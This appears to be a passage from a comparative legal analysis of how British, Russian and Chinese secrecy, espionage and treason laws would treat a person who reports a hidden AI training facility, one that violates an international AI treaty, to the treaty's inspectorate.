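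The Act mentions international organisations, which it defines as organisations with only states as members, several times, but never as forbidden recipients. Section 3 protects confidential information that Britain has received from one, and section 6 protects British secrets that leak from one after Britain has shared them in confidence. The drafters evidently expected the government to share secrets with such bodies, but did not give individual officials a right to do so.

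### Who can give permission

Section 7 defines lawful authority. Crown servants have it only when they disclose information in accordance with their official duty. Contractors need official authorisation, unless they disclose the information as part of the work they were hired for and break no official restriction. Anyone else may disclose the information to a Crown servant whose job covers the matter, or to others with official authorisation.

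People are not guilty if they believed that they had authority and had no reasonable cause to think otherwise. The engineer might try this defence by citing the Paris Call's pledge of secure channels, or a treaty clause that invites reports. But the pledge does not clearly extend to recipients abroad, and an official who has signed the usual secrecy declaration would struggle to show that the belief was reasonable. The defence is more likely to succeed for a company employee who has never been briefed on official secrets.

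A Crown servant, a contractor or a "prescribed body" may give authorisations. The Secretary of State prescribes a body by naming it in an order approved by both Houses of Parliament. Section 7 does not expressly require a prescribed body to be British. A government could apparently let contractors talk to an inspectorate by prescribing the inspectorate in a short order, without a new Act. Civil servants would still need to show that the disclosure was part of their official duty.

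### No public-interest defence: Shayler and Gunn

David Shayler worked for MI5 from 1991 to 1996. In 1997 he gave documents to the *Mail on Sunday*, some of them marked top secret, and left the country. Britain tried and failed to extradite him from France, but he returned in 2000 to face trial. He said he had exposed illegality and incompetence that put lives at risk. The trial judge ruled that this was no defence, and the Court of Appeal agreed, noting in *Regina v Shayler* (2001) that Parliament had discussed and rejected a public-good defence.

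In *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords upheld the ruling and found the Act compatible with the right to free expression. The judges reasoned that the ban on disclosure was not absolute. Shayler could have taken his concerns to a staff counsellor, the police, the Attorney General or ministers. He could also have asked for permission to tell others and challenged a refusal in court, though he would have had to accept the result if he lost. A jury convicted him in November 2002, and he was sentenced to six months in prison.

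Everyone on the judges' list of alternatives works for the British state. An engineer could ask for permission to write to the inspectorate, but the people hiding the data centre might then learn who has found out. Judicial review is a little more useful, because ministers would have to give a judge some reason for refusing. But British courts usually defer to ministers on national security, and the engineer would have to obey a ruling against them while the violation continued.

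The ruling concerned only section 1, on intelligence staff, and section 4, on information about crime and interception. UK Human Rights Blog's *Official secrets and the powerful disinfectant* (2011) found in it "some limited hope" for journalists, who are covered by section 5. That section applies to people who receive secrets from an official or contractor, so it could also apply to a company employee who got a file from a friend in a ministry. For secrets about intelligence, defence or international relations, prosecutors must prove that the onward disclosure was damaging and that the person knew or had reason to know this.

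The courts have not entirely ruled out a defence of necessity, in which the defendant claims to have broken the law to prevent something worse. In Shayler's case, the Court of Appeal thought the defence could apply where someone's life was in imminent danger, and the Lords left the point open because his facts did not raise it. In early 2003 Katharine Gunn, a translator at GCHQ, leaked an email in which the US National Security Agency asked for help in spying on UN Security Council delegations before a vote on the Iraq war. Prosecutors charged her under section 1. Her lawyers planned to argue necessity, on the basis that she had acted to prevent deaths in an unlawful war, and asked for the government's legal advice on the invasion.

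When her trial opened in February 2004, the prosecution offered no evidence. The Attorney General told Parliament that prosecutors could not disprove necessity on the facts of her case. Ken Macdonald, Director of Public Prosecutions at the time, gave a different account in 2019, saying that a fair trial would have required the government to disclose material that would have harmed national security.

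Gunn's case set no precedent, and her argument would be harder to make about AI, because a training run above an agreed limit is a less immediate danger than a war that is weeks away. The case is more useful to the engineer as a lesson in tactics. A person on trial for revealing a treaty violation would ask for the project's records and the government's legal advice on the treaty, and ministers might well decide that a conviction was not worth releasing them.

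### The Law Commission's proposal

The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, recommended a public-interest defence in its September 2020 report on the protection of official data. Defendants would have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was in the public interest for the recipient to know the information and for it to be disclosed in the way it was. The Commission also proposed an independent commissioner to investigate officials' complaints of wrongdoing.

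The Commission's proposed defence would suit disclosures to an inspectorate better than disclosures to a newspaper. The jury would consider whether the recipient ought to have the information, and someone who reported confidentially to an inspection body that Britain had helped to set up would have a strong case. But the Commission also wanted to drop the requirement that a disclosure by an official or contractor be damaging, relying instead on what they knew or believed about the risk of harm, and to raise the maximum sentence for the worst cases. An engineer who failed to prove the defence would be worse off than under the present law.

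The government was wary of the public-interest defence from the start, and the espionage bill it brought to Parliament in 2022 left the leak offences unchanged. Jonathan Hall, a barrister appointed by the Home Secretary as independent reviewer of the new law, attributes this to the government's wish to avoid "this thorny issue" (*State Threats Legislation in 2024*, Hall 2025). In July 2026 the Official Secrets Act 1989 still had no such defence, and its maximum sentence was still two years.

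### Section 1 of the National Security Act 2023

The National Security Act 2023 replaced the Official Secrets Act 1911, under which Britain had prosecuted spies for a century. To convict someone under section 1, prosecutors must prove that the person obtained or disclosed "protected" information, that their purpose was prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom, and that there was a link to a foreign power, which the Act calls the foreign power condition. The offence applies to people of any nationality, anywhere in the world.

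Information is protected if someone restricts access to it to protect the country's safety or interests, or if one would reasonably expect them to. Hall points out that no marking is necessary and that a locked door or a password is enough. The defendant does not have to know that the information is protected. People outside government can also impose the restriction. In one of Hall's examples a private scientist does so, and the offence seems to apply even if the scientist overestimates the importance of the work, though Hall would not expect a prosecution without some objective risk. So a company's training logs could qualify if the company locked them away to protect national security. If it did so only to keep them from competitors, section 1 probably does not apply, but the Act has another offence for trade secrets.

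The required state of mind is also easier to prove than intent to harm. The prosecution need only show that the defendant knew the purpose was prejudicial, or ought reasonably to have known it given what else they knew. Hall stresses that this is a test of knowledge, not of motive or belief. Otherwise, he writes, defendants could argue about whether they truly believed that Britain would be better off if official secrets were shared abroad. The engineer would want to make roughly that argument.

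### Who decides what Britain's interests are

The Act does not define "safety or interests". According to Hall, the government wanted to keep the meaning courts had given the phrase in older cases, above all in *Chandler v DPP*, a House of Lords decision reported in 1964. Terry Chandler and other anti-nuclear campaigners had planned to block the runway at Wethersfield, an Essex air base used by American bombers. They wanted to argue at trial that Britain would be safer without nuclear weapons, but the courts would not let them. The Lords held that the interests of the state are the objects of state policy, which the Crown sets on the advice of ministers. They also distinguished the campaigners' immediate purpose of stopping the aircraft from their ultimate hope of peace.

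In the test case, *Chandler* weakens the engineer's position, though perhaps less than it first appears. The report's immediate purpose is to tell the inspectorate about the data centre, which the ministers who approved it want to keep hidden. But the same government ratified the treaty, so compliance is also state policy, and the only policy it has announced. To prove prejudice, prosecutors might need an official to testify that the real policy was to cheat. A judge can close the courtroom to the public to protect national security, but the government would still be putting its own violation on the court record.

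*Chandler* could be limited in two other ways. First, Lord Reid, one of the judges, said that ministers do not always have the last word on what is in the public interest, and he treated the deployment of the armed forces as a special matter. A civilian AI project is different from a military deployment, so the ruling might not extend to it. Second, if an agency had broken the treaty without telling ministers, its project would not be state policy in the sense used in *Chandler*. Hall doubts that a sixty-year-old case about military airfields gives enough guidance for an Act that also protects economic interests.

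Juries do not always follow a judge's directions. In 1985 Clive Ponting, a Ministry of Defence official, stood trial under the old leak law for sending a member of Parliament papers about the sinking of an Argentine cruiser, the *General Belgrano*. The judge told the jurors that the interests of the state meant the policy of the government of the day, but they acquitted him. In 1989 Parliament removed the phrase Ponting had relied on from the leak offences, but the word "interests" is again central to section 1.

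### Whether the inspectorate supplies a foreign link

Section 32 defines "foreign power" as a foreign head of state acting in a public capacity, a foreign government or part of one, its agencies and authorities, bodies that administer an area abroad, and governing parties. International organisations are not on the list. The omission looks deliberate, because Parliament had defined "international organisation" separately from "State" in the 1989 Act and could have done the same here. Hall thinks the clause on administering an area could in principle cover a supranational body such as the European Union. An inspectorate administers no territory, so the clause should not cover one.

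The test in section 31 is whether the defendant acted for or on behalf of a foreign power, so the recipient can be someone else. This includes conduct that a foreign power instigates or directs, gives financial or other assistance for, collaborates in, or agrees to. The relationship may be indirect. The Act gives the example of a chain of companies, and an international secretariat could presumably also be the link. The defendant must know of the relationship or have reason to know of it.

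An engineer who sends one unprompted letter to the secretariat is probably outside these provisions, but small changes could bring the engineer within them. If an inspector on loan from a foreign ministry wrote back asking for more documents, sending them would look like collaboration. If a member state promised asylum or paid for a flight before the engineer sent anything, that could count as assistance from a foreign power. The proposals to reward AI whistleblowers or give them asylum could therefore create the link that turns a leak into espionage. Even a treaty clause that invites reports could help create that link, because every foreign party to the treaty would have agreed to such disclosures in advance. A court might be reluctant to hold this against the defendant when Britain had agreed to them too.

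Section 31(5) is a bigger problem because the condition also holds if the person "intends the conduct in question to benefit a foreign power". No foreign power has to ask for the help or know about it, and prosecutors need not identify a particular one. Hall calls this the non-contact version of the condition and says it is certainly aimed at officials who plan to sell secrets to the highest bidder. In a broadly similar older case, Edward Devenney, a Royal Navy petty officer angry at missing a promotion, rang the Russian embassy and offered it submarine secrets. He was jailed for eight years in 2012 under the 1911 Act, according to a textbook from Oxford University Press. But the new clause is not limited to people like Devenney. Hall notes that nothing qualifies the word "benefit", so a small advantage may be enough.

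The engineer would reply that the aim was to make Britain keep the treaty, and that any gain to other governments was a side effect. This may not show a lack of intent, because under English criminal law a jury may find that defendants intended a result they knew was virtually certain, even if it was not their aim. An inspectorate with proof of a violation will almost certainly tell its members, who would gain from knowing. If that is enough, the condition covers a lot of innocent activity. Hall accepts this, citing people who argue for arming Ukraine or returning the Elgin Marbles, but replies that meeting the condition is not a crime without the other elements of an offence.

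No court seems to have decided the question. The narrower reading is more reasonable for an offence that carries life imprisonment, and a judge may well adopt it, but the engineer would be rash to count on that.

### What the collapse of the Cash and Berry case changed

The old law was harder to use. In April 2024 prosecutors charged Christopher Cash, a parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, a teacher, with passing information to China. Both denied it. The alleged acts took place before the 2023 Act came into force, so they were charged under the 1911 Act, which required that the information be useful to an "enemy". In a case about Bulgarians who spied for Russia, judges had interpreted "enemy" to include a state that threatened Britain's national security at the time of the offence. Prosecutors concluded that they needed the government to testify that China had been such a threat.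 They did not get a statement they considered sufficient and dropped the case in September 2025.

Under the 2023 Act, prosecutors do not have to prove that a foreign power is hostile. This closes the gap that ended the Cash and Berry case, but it also means that France or Canada counts as a foreign power in the same way as Russia. Disclosing to an inspectorate made up entirely of Britain's allies would be no safer in this respect. Prosecutors still depend on officials for evidence about national security, because under section 1 they will normally need a witness to explain how the defendant's purpose harmed British interests.

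The Attorney General must also consent to any prosecution under either Act. Hall thinks this is a real safeguard on the whole, but of limited comfort to someone who wants to know in advance whether an act is legal. The safeguard is weaker than usual in the test case because the Attorney General, who should act independently, is a member of the government that the engineer has accused of cheating.

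Courts have considered very little of this. By December 2025, ten people had been charged under the 2023 Act and four convicted, according to the Home Office's *Government response to the report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats* (2025). The offences it lists for those four do not include disclosing protected information or trade secrets.

### Trade secrets, intelligence services and photographs

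Section 2 makes it a crime to obtain or disclose a trade secret without authorisation if the foreign power condition is met. The maximum sentence is fourteen years. A trade secret is information that is not generally known in its field, has economic value that publicity would reduce, and is of a kind its owner would be expected to guard. Training logs from a frontier model fit this definition well, and a chip inventory fits it less well. Prosecutors need not prove harm to national security. Hall observes that only the foreign power condition separates business rivals, or journalists with a leaked file, from a national security prosecution, and the same is true of the engineer.

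Section 3 makes it an offence to assist a foreign intelligence service, also with a maximum sentence of fourteen years. It applies to anyone who intends to give such a service material help with its UK-related activities, or who knows or ought to know that their conduct is likely to give such help. The Act defines a foreign intelligence service very broadly, as any person whose functions include intelligence activities for a foreign power. Hall gives the example of an AI researcher who publishes code that is likely to help a foreign agency hack British computers. An inspectorate that studies satellite images and collects tips does similar work to an intelligence service, but for a treaty body to which Britain belongs. Individual inspectors who also work for their national intelligence agencies could still fall within the definition.

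Here the engineer has a defence that section 1 lacks. Under section 3(7) a person is not guilty if the conduct was in accordance with an agreement to which the United Kingdom was a party, or related to activities that others carried out in accordance with one. Ministers had in mind cases such as foreign intelligence officers who have declared their presence to the government, but the wording also fits a treaty that lets inspectors gather evidence in Britain. Once the engineer produces some evidence of this defence, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. It should not matter whether Parliament has turned the treaty into domestic law, since the defence does not require this. The defence is weak if the treaty does not let inspectors take evidence from informants, because receiving the envelope would then hardly be "in accordance with" it.

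The treaty may protect an engineer accused of helping a foreign spy service, but it gives the engineer no express defence under sections 1 and 2.

Section 4 makes it a crime, punishable by up to fourteen years in prison, to enter, approach or photograph a "prohibited place" for a purpose that the person knows or ought to know is prejudicial to British interests. The foreign power condition does not apply. Prohibited places include Crown land used for defence and buildings that the intelligence agencies own or control and use, and the Secretary of State can add others because of the information or technology inside them. A secret data centre could easily qualify, and Hall warns that a building may have no outward sign of its status. An engineer who adds a picture of the site to the report may therefore commit a more serious offence than one who only describes it. The section also covers anyone,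 anywhere in the world, who inspects existing photographs for such a purpose. On its face, that could include the inspectorate's own analysts unless they have immunity.

### Could Britain designate the inspectorate?

Parliament passed the National Security (State Threats) Act on 8 July 2026, and the government has already begun to use it, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Act lets the Home Secretary designate a body if they reasonably believe it is or has been involved in "foreign power threat activity" and consider designation necessary to protect the country's safety or interests. This power is modelled on the power to ban terrorist organisations. The Home Office's *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026) presents the new power as a way to disrupt the proxies that foreign states use for espionage, sabotage and violence.

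The UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* does not exclude international organisations, and its definition of "body" includes "any association or combination of persons". Threat activity includes conduct that facilitates a section 1 offence, and an inspectorate that invites British officials to send it secret files might be doing that. But this reasoning is somewhat circular, because those officials commit a section 1 offence only if the foreign power condition is met. The Home Secretary would therefore first have to take the broad view of that condition.

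Designation would make the dispute over section 32 irrelevant, because sections 1 and 2 now also apply where the defendant acts for a designated body or intends to benefit one. An engineer who wrote to a designated inspectorate would almost certainly meet that test, and could face a life sentence under section 1 if prosecutors proved the rest of the offence. Supporting a designated body, assisting it and accepting benefits from it are also new offences, with sentences of up to fourteen years. Accepting a reward for the report would fall under the last of these.

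A government is unlikely to designate the inspectorate of a treaty it still belongs to. That would be an open break with the treaty, which a government hiding a violation has good reason to avoid. Both Houses would have to approve the designation, after the fact in urgent cases, and the inspectorate could apply to have it removed and appeal to a specialist tribunal. The Home Office's *National Security (State Threats) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) give a foreign intelligence service, a mercenary group and a sabotage network as examples of bodies ministers might designate. They also state that the new offences leave diplomatic and similar immunities intact. The offence of assisting a designated body has a defence for conduct under an agreement to which Britain is a party. According to the notes, this might be an agreement with the designated body itself.

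The power is more likely to matter in less direct cases. Ministers might designate a foreign state's AI laboratory or a state-backed company that lends experts to the inspectorate. Or they might designate the inspectorate of a treaty that Britain never joined or has left.

### The engineer's position under British law

The official in **variant A** almost certainly commits an offence under the 1989 Act, because the memorandum concerns defence, intelligence or relations with the inspectorate and the disclosure has no lawful authority. The official could still argue that the disclosure did no damage, unless they work for an intelligence agency or have been given a notice. Shayler and Keogh were each sentenced to six months, far less than Winner or Hale in the United States. A judge who found the foreign power condition met would have to treat it as an aggravating factor, but could not impose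 more than two years.

A section 1 charge is possible and would be much more serious. Prosecutors would have to persuade a jury that the official acted for a foreign power or meant to benefit one, and that enforcing a treaty Britain had ratified was prejudicial to Britain. They would probably prefer the charge that is easier to prove unless the official had dealt directly with a foreign government or had sent far more than was needed to prove the violation.

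For the company employee in **variant B**, the lesser charge may not be available. If the company trains the model for a ministry, the employee is a contractor, and logs from a military or intelligence project fall under the 1989 Act, but logs from a civilian project may not. If they don't, prosecutors would have to choose between the trade secrets offence, which carries up to fourteen years in prison, and section 1, and both depend on the foreign power condition. Depending on how a court reads the word "intends", an employee who sends unclassified business records could face a maximum sentence seven times that of an official who leaks a secret memorandum, or could have committed neither of these offences.

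**Variant C** gives an official little protection, because the 1989 Act, too, covers information as well as documents. An uncleared employee is much safer, because an address is unlikely to be a trade secret and the 1989 Act applies only if the employee works on a government contract or learned the address from someone who does. Section 1 could still apply if the location was secret for national security reasons, but prosecutors would again need the foreign link. This employee should leave out photographs and not accept help from any government before sending the tip.

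## Russia: treason by assisting an international organisation

Article 275 of Russia's Criminal Code, on treason, covers help given to international organisations as well as foreign states, even if the help involves no secret. Russian prosecutors therefore would not have to argue, as British prosecutors would, that an inspectorate or somebody behind it counts as a foreign power. A foreigner who passes on state secrets commits espionage under Article 276 instead, which carries a minimum sentence of ten years.

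### Article 275 before and after November 2012

Parliament rewrote the article in Federal Law 190-FZ, which took effect on 14 November 2012. SOVA Center, a Moscow research group, published the old wording in English. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, included the new wording in its *Opinion on Federal Law N. 121-FZ on Non-Commercial Organisations* (2014), which also covers the treason law.

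| Element | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forms of treason | Espionage, disclosing state secrets "or other assistance" | Espionage, disclosing state secrets, or "financial, material, technical, consultative or other assistance" |
| Recipients | A foreign state, a foreign organisation or their representatives | A foreign state, an international or foreign organisation or their representatives |
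| What the recipient is doing | "Hostile activities" | "Activities" |
| What those activities threaten | Russia's "external security" | Russia's "security" |
| How the person learned the secret | Not specified | Through service, work, study or other cases set by law |

Under the old text, a defendant could argue that an organisation Russia had helped to found was not "foreign". The word "international" removes that argument, and the article makes no exception for bodies to which Russia belongs. In 2012, a council that advises the president on civil society warned that the law could apply to information shared with the United Nations and the Council of Europe, both of which then had Russia as a member (Human Rights Watch, 2012).

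The removal of the words "hostile" and "external" probably matters more to the engineer. An inspectorate whose inspections Russia agreed to is hard to describe as hostile. Prosecutors now need only show activity against Russia's security, and the article does not define "security". The term could be read very broadly, since the 2021 National Security Strategy lists information security, scientific and technological development and traditional values among the country's priorities.

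In *The Quality of Criminal Law Protection of State Secrets*, Voronin (2017) thought the change was smaller than it looks. He said the article still protects only external security, and that legislators dropped the word because they had lengthened the list of punishable acts. Some officials also still speak of hostility. *Conditions for Criminal Liability for Treason*, an explainer on a local government website in the Kostroma region, calls treason "hostile activity" by a citizen. A defence lawyer could cite both sources, but neither binds a court.

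The named kinds of help barely widen the offence, since "other assistance" already covered help of any sort. They mainly give investigators explicit wording for charging a donor or an adviser.

A change in the grammar could do more harm to a cleared official. The old article spoke of disclosing secrets "or *other* assistance" in hostile activities, which implied that disclosure was a kind of assistance and also required hostile activity. The new article treats disclosure separately from assistance, and the words about Russia's security qualify only the assistance. Read this way, an official who hands a state secret to an international organisation commits treason even if the organisation does nothing against Russia.

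### Assistance without a secret

The assistance clause does not mention secrets. On 27 February 2022, three days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the Prosecutor General's Office warned that financial, advisory or other help to a foreign state acting against Russia's security shows signs of treason, according to RG-RB, a Russian-language newspaper in Germany. The paper adds that the Criminal Code can also apply to acts committed abroad, even if they are legal there. Ksenia Karelina, for example, made her donation in the United States.

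Prosecutors must still prove that the help was for activity directed against Russia's security. The engineer's best argument is that Russia ratified a treaty allowing the inspectorate's work, and a state can hardly agree to inspections and then call them an attack on its security. The prosecution would answer that the inspectorate was harmless until it received the engineer's report, and that the report exposed a project on which Russia's security depends and invited sanctions. A Russian court would probably accept the FSB's view of what threatens security, although the text better supports the engineer's argument.

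A later amendment gives the defence another argument. Article 280.4, which punishes public calls for activity against state security, defines such activity as committing at least one of several dozen listed crimes. An inspectorate does not commit any of these crimes by reading the mail it receives. But the definition applies only to Article 280.4, and the list includes treason itself, so using it to interpret Article 275 would be partly circular.

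### The FSB's reasons and the Venice Commission's objections

The Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the KGB, drafted the 2012 law. The government first sent the bill to parliament in December 2008, but President Dmitry Medvedev returned it for revision a few weeks later after human rights advocates warned that the authorities could read it too broadly. SOVA Center found few signs of revision when the bill came back in September 2012.

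In its memorandum, the FSB complained that prosecutors had to prove that an act was "hostile". It also argued that foreign secret services actively used foreign governmental and private organisations to harm Russia. In a rare public comment, the agency added that the law dated from the 1960s and that spies' methods had changed since.

This argument has some merit, because intelligence services do hide behind other organisations and hostility can be difficult to prove in court. Britain dropped a similar requirement in its National Security Act 2023, but section 1 of that Act still covers only restricted information. The Russian assistance clause has no comparable limit.

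On 12 November 2012, President Vladimir Putin told his human rights council that he was ready to look at the bill again and that the definition of treason should not be any broader. He signed it into law the same day. His spokesman later said Putin had meant that the law could be changed if problems arose, according to The Moscow Times' *Treason Law Expanded Despite Putin's Pledge*.

The Venice Commission called the new provisions "overly broad and vague" in June 2014 and asked Russia to revise them. It accepted that states may prosecute treason, but thought a person could not tell from the text which contacts were legal. Activists routinely brief foreign bodies on human rights in Russia, and this might count as "consultative" assistance. The Commission also cited the UN Human Rights Committee's view that treason laws should not generally cover information about commerce or scientific progress,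 a view that would help an engineer who sends training logs.

Another of its arguments, based on the UN's 1998 declaration on human rights defenders, fits an AI inspectorate less well. The declaration's promise of unhindered communication covers only international bodies competent to receive communications on human rights, and an agency that counts chips is not obviously such a body.

The opinion wrongly attributes to the law a passage about threats to the "constitutional order" and territorial integrity. Similar wording appeared in the bill, but not in the enacted article as the Commission itself translates it. The rest of the criticism does not depend on this error. Russia left the Council of Europe in 2022 and has since widened the law further.

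### Confidential cooperation with an international organisation

In July 2022 Russia's parliament passed Law 260-FZ, *On Amendments to the Criminal Code and the Code of Criminal Procedure*. It added a new form of treason, going over to the enemy, and created Article 275.1. This article punishes a citizen who establishes and maintains confidential cooperation with a representative of a foreign state or of an international or foreign organisation, with the aim of helping them in activity knowingly directed against Russia's security. It applies only if the act does not amount to treason, and the sentence is three to eight years.

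One unprompted letter is probably too little to "establish and maintain" cooperation. An organised whistleblower programme with the regular meetings and confidential channels that Baker and colleagues recommend would match the description of the offence, unless the court accepts that the inspectorate's work is not directed against Russia's security. In other countries, these features protect informants.

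Article 275.1 exempts people from punishment if they voluntarily report the contact to the authorities in time and have carried out none of the tasks they were given. Article 275 also exempts anyone who helps prevent further damage to Russia's interests. An engineer who had already sent the evidence might qualify by telling the FSB what the inspectorate knows, which would help the government hide the violation.

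The same law created Article 283.2, which is relevant to the proposals to offer AI whistleblowers asylum. It sets a maximum of three years in prison for people who have or had access to state secrets and leave Russia knowing that the law restricts their right to travel. Unlawfully sending a document or disk containing state secrets out of the country carries up to four years, if the facts do not support a more serious charge. A cleared official who sent the memorandum abroad and then fled could therefore commit two separate crimes.

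### Life imprisonment, and decisions of bodies Russia has not joined

Law 157-FZ, which Putin signed on 28 April 2023, raised the maximum penalty for treason from twenty years to life, as reported in Interfax's *Putin signs bill on life imprisonment for treason, tougher punishment for sabotage*. It also created Article 284.3, which sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for helping to carry out decisions of international organisations in which Russia does not take part. TASS's *New law sets penalty for complying with illegal decisions of international organizations* described these decisions as "illegal", but Article 284.3 does not contain that word.

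The article's wording is ambiguous. Skoblikov (2024), in *Criminal Liability for Assisting in the Execution of Decisions of International Organizations*, quotes the text and finds two possible readings. It refers to decisions of international organisations to which Russia does not belong "or" of foreign state bodies, followed by the words "on the criminal prosecution" of Russian officials and soldiers. If those words describe only the foreign bodies' decisions, the article covers help with any decision of such an organisation. If they describe both, it covers only help with prosecutions.

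Skoblikov prefers the narrow reading, mainly because of how the article came about. In March 2023 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. A month later about 300 deputies added the article to an unrelated bill, which reached its final vote the day after their amendment appeared. He also points out that Russian companies often agree to settle disputes before foreign arbitration bodies, and that the broad reading would make it a crime to comply with their awards. These are good arguments, but no official interpretation had settled the question when he wrote.

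How the article would apply to an AI agreement depends on whether Russia takes part in it. If Russia joined, the part about international organisations would not apply, so the engineer in the test case would not face this charge, which carries five years, for writing to the inspectorate. Treason, which carries life, and confidential cooperation would remain offences because neither depends on membership. The part of the article about foreign state bodies would also still apply. An engineer who helped a French prosecutor bring charges against Russian officials over the hidden data centre could still commit a crime under that part.

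If Russia stayed out of the treaty, it would have no obligations under it, but a Russian might still help the inspectorate. Under the broad reading, answering the inspectorate's formal request for information about Russian data centres would be a crime. Helping it to enforce a decision about a data centre near Paris might be one too. Skoblikov uses a similar example to show how much the broad reading covers. In his example, a Russian in France helps to carry out a European Court judgment against France. The narrow reading would cover neither act, since inspectorates do not prosecute people. Even the broad reading requires a decision that the person helps to carry out, so it should not cover an unsolicited tip sent before the inspectorate had decided anything.

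If Russia left a treaty, the legal position would presumably change on the day the withdrawal took effect. A report sent while Russia was still a member should remain outside the article, but an engineer who kept answering inspectors' questions afterwards would risk prosecution. A government that expected exposure could give notice and wait for the withdrawal to take effect. The article does not make clear whether Russia "takes part" in a treaty it has signed but not ratified.

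Prosecutors seem to have had little need for the article so far. *Enemies, Not Criminals* (2026), by Political Prisoners Support. Memorial, found no case under it in a database running to the end of May 2026, although legislators have since allowed courts to confiscate property for the offence. The article applies only where the facts do not amount to treason, espionage or confidential cooperation, and Russian investigators have been quick to find treason.

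### Counting the treason cases

The fullest count comes from First Department, a group of human rights lawyers, working with Parubets Analytics. It covers verdicts under articles 275, 275.1, 276 and 276.1, the last of which is a newer offence of helping an enemy. The Moscow Times' *Two Verdicts a Day* (2026) reported the results for July to September 2026, and BlackSeaNews republished them. Courts issued 186 verdicts against at least 203 people, the most in any quarter on record. Of those people, 183 were convicted of treason, 12 of espionage, five of helping an enemy and three of confidential cooperation.

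The courts convicted 487 people in the first nine months of 2026, more than the 478 that First Department counted in all of 2025. The figure for 2024 was at least 385 (NeMoskva, 2026). Such convictions were rare before the full-scale invasion. First Department puts the total for all the pre-war years at 170, and the average sentence in the first half of 2026 at close to sixteen years (Political Prisoners Support. Memorial, *Number of 'high treason' and 'espionage' cases this year exceeds total*, 2026).

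Official figures are lower. The Supreme Court counted 219 treason verdicts in 2025, compared with 145 people convicted in 2024 and 39 in 2023, according to The Insider's *Russia's Supreme Court reports 460% increase in treason convictions over two years*. Adding the court's figures for espionage (14) and cooperation with foreigners (29) gives 262, just over half of First Department's total.

Part of the gap may exist because the official statistics leave out courts in the occupied parts of Ukraine, as The New Times' *In Russia, 115 people were convicted of treason in half a year* (2025) notes. Ivan Pavlov, First Department's founder, suspects that officials cut the numbers because they found them embarrassing, but he calls this a guess. Outsiders cannot easily check either count. Courts withheld the names of 167 of the 203 people convicted in the third quarter, and the Supreme Court's statistics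 department left treason out of its published tables for 2025, according to Fontanka's *Judicial Department Hid Statistics on Treason, Terrorist Attacks and Desertion* (2026).

These are mostly wartime cases, and they may be a poor guide to how Russia would treat an informant in peacetime. Of the 203 people, 87 also faced terrorism charges, and about a quarter of those convicted in the first half of the year were Ukrainians. But the engineer should still expect a treason charge, and cannot rely on the eight-year maximum for confidential cooperation under Article 275.1. Memorial found that investigators now open treason cases where they once used that milder article, and that they often upgrade existing cases to treason.

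### Svetlana Davydova and Vladimir Kara-Murza

In April 2014 Svetlana Davydova, a mother of seven from Vyazma, called the Ukrainian embassy in Moscow. She said the military base near her home had emptied and she had overheard a soldier on a minibus talking about a secret deployment. She thought the troops might be going to Ukraine, and she wanted to prevent deaths. FSB officers arrested her in January 2015 and took her to Moscow's Lefortovo prison on a treason charge. Tens of thousands of people signed a petition for her release, and investigators let her go home after about two weeks. They dropped the case in March, reportedly because a new group of experts found no state secret in what she had said.

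Her call closely resembles an uncleared employee's tip in variant C. She was lucky in the result, which depended on there being no secret involved. Investigators could have used the assistance clause, which was already in the code, but did not.

In April 2023 a Moscow court sentenced Vladimir Kara-Murza, an opposition politician with Russian and British citizenship, to 25 years in prison for treason and two other offences. According to his lawyer, the treason charge rested on speeches he had given in Lisbon, Helsinki and Washington criticising the Russian authorities. The speeches were public and contained no secrets. The other two offences were spreading "false information" about the army in a speech to legislators in Arizona, and working with an "undesirable" organisation. Russia released him in August 2024 in a prisoner exchange with Western countries.

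He had campaigned for years for Western sanctions on Russian officials, which helps explain why he was punished so severely. An unknown engineer would be a less obvious target. Legally, though, his case hurts the engineer more than Davydova's helps. If public criticism can count as assistance against Russia's security, so can private evidence that Russia is breaking a treaty, which is far more useful to foreign governments than a speech.

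### The engineer's position under Russian law

**Variant A** is treason by disclosure if the memorandum contains a state secret, as a marked document almost certainly would. Prosecutors would not have to prove anything about the inspectorate's aims. Under the 1993 law on state secrets, only the federal government can approve the transfer of such information to an international organisation. The minimum sentence is normally twelve years, and recent practice suggests a term between that and the high teens. In the 1990s the chemist Vil Mirzayanov and the former naval officer Alexander Nikitin escaped conviction after revealing military hazards, but the courts have become much harsher since. The official can no longer appeal to the European Court of Human Rights, where the naval journalist Grigory Pasko lost his case.

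In **variant B** the lack of a classification marking protects the employee less than it would in the United States. The 1993 law covers research of major defence or economic importance that affects state security, and a hidden frontier model would fit that description well. Investigators can also ask experts to look for secrets after the disclosure. Anatoly Maslov, a specialist in hypersonic flight, was sentenced to fourteen years for treason in 2024, although colleagues said their institute had checked its scientists' papers and talks for restricted information. If the experts found no secret in the logs, prosecutors could still treat the disclosure as "other assistance". Disclosing commercial secrets is a milder charge, but the FSB would have little reason to settle for it.

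**Variant C** would very likely also be treason. An official who gives the address from memory discloses the same secret as in variant A. An uncleared employee who sends one sentence can be guilty of assistance, although this person runs the smallest risk in the United States and Britain. The employee's best defence is that a body enforcing a treaty Russia ratified is not acting against Russia's security. This argument is sound, but relying on it would be unwise after the Kara-Murza verdict. In Russia, the main advantage of a tip over documents is practical, since a tip leaves the FSB less evidence for finding the sender.

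## China: supplying secrets or unpublished information to anyone abroad

Chinese prosecutors can charge someone who reports to an inspectorate even if no foreign government is involved and no document was marked secret. Article 111 of the National People's Congress' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) applies to anyone who steals, spies on, buys or illegally provides "state secrets or intelligence" for an organisation, institution or individual outside the country. Unlike Russia's treason article, it does not cover assistance in general, so prosecutors must show that the accused obtained or provided some information. But they do not have to prove the recipient's aims, and the article makes no exception for bodies to which China belongs.

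Mainland law also treats Hong Kong as "outside the country" for this purpose, although Hong Kong has its own security law against dealings with "external forces". Under the rules that implement the Counterespionage Law, an overseas organisation includes its branches in China, and an overseas individual includes a foreigner who lives there. Those definitions are not part of the Criminal Law, but a court would probably read Article 111 the same way. If it did, handing the envelope to an inspector in Beijing would give the engineer no more legal protection than posting it to Vienna.

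### Sentences under Article 111

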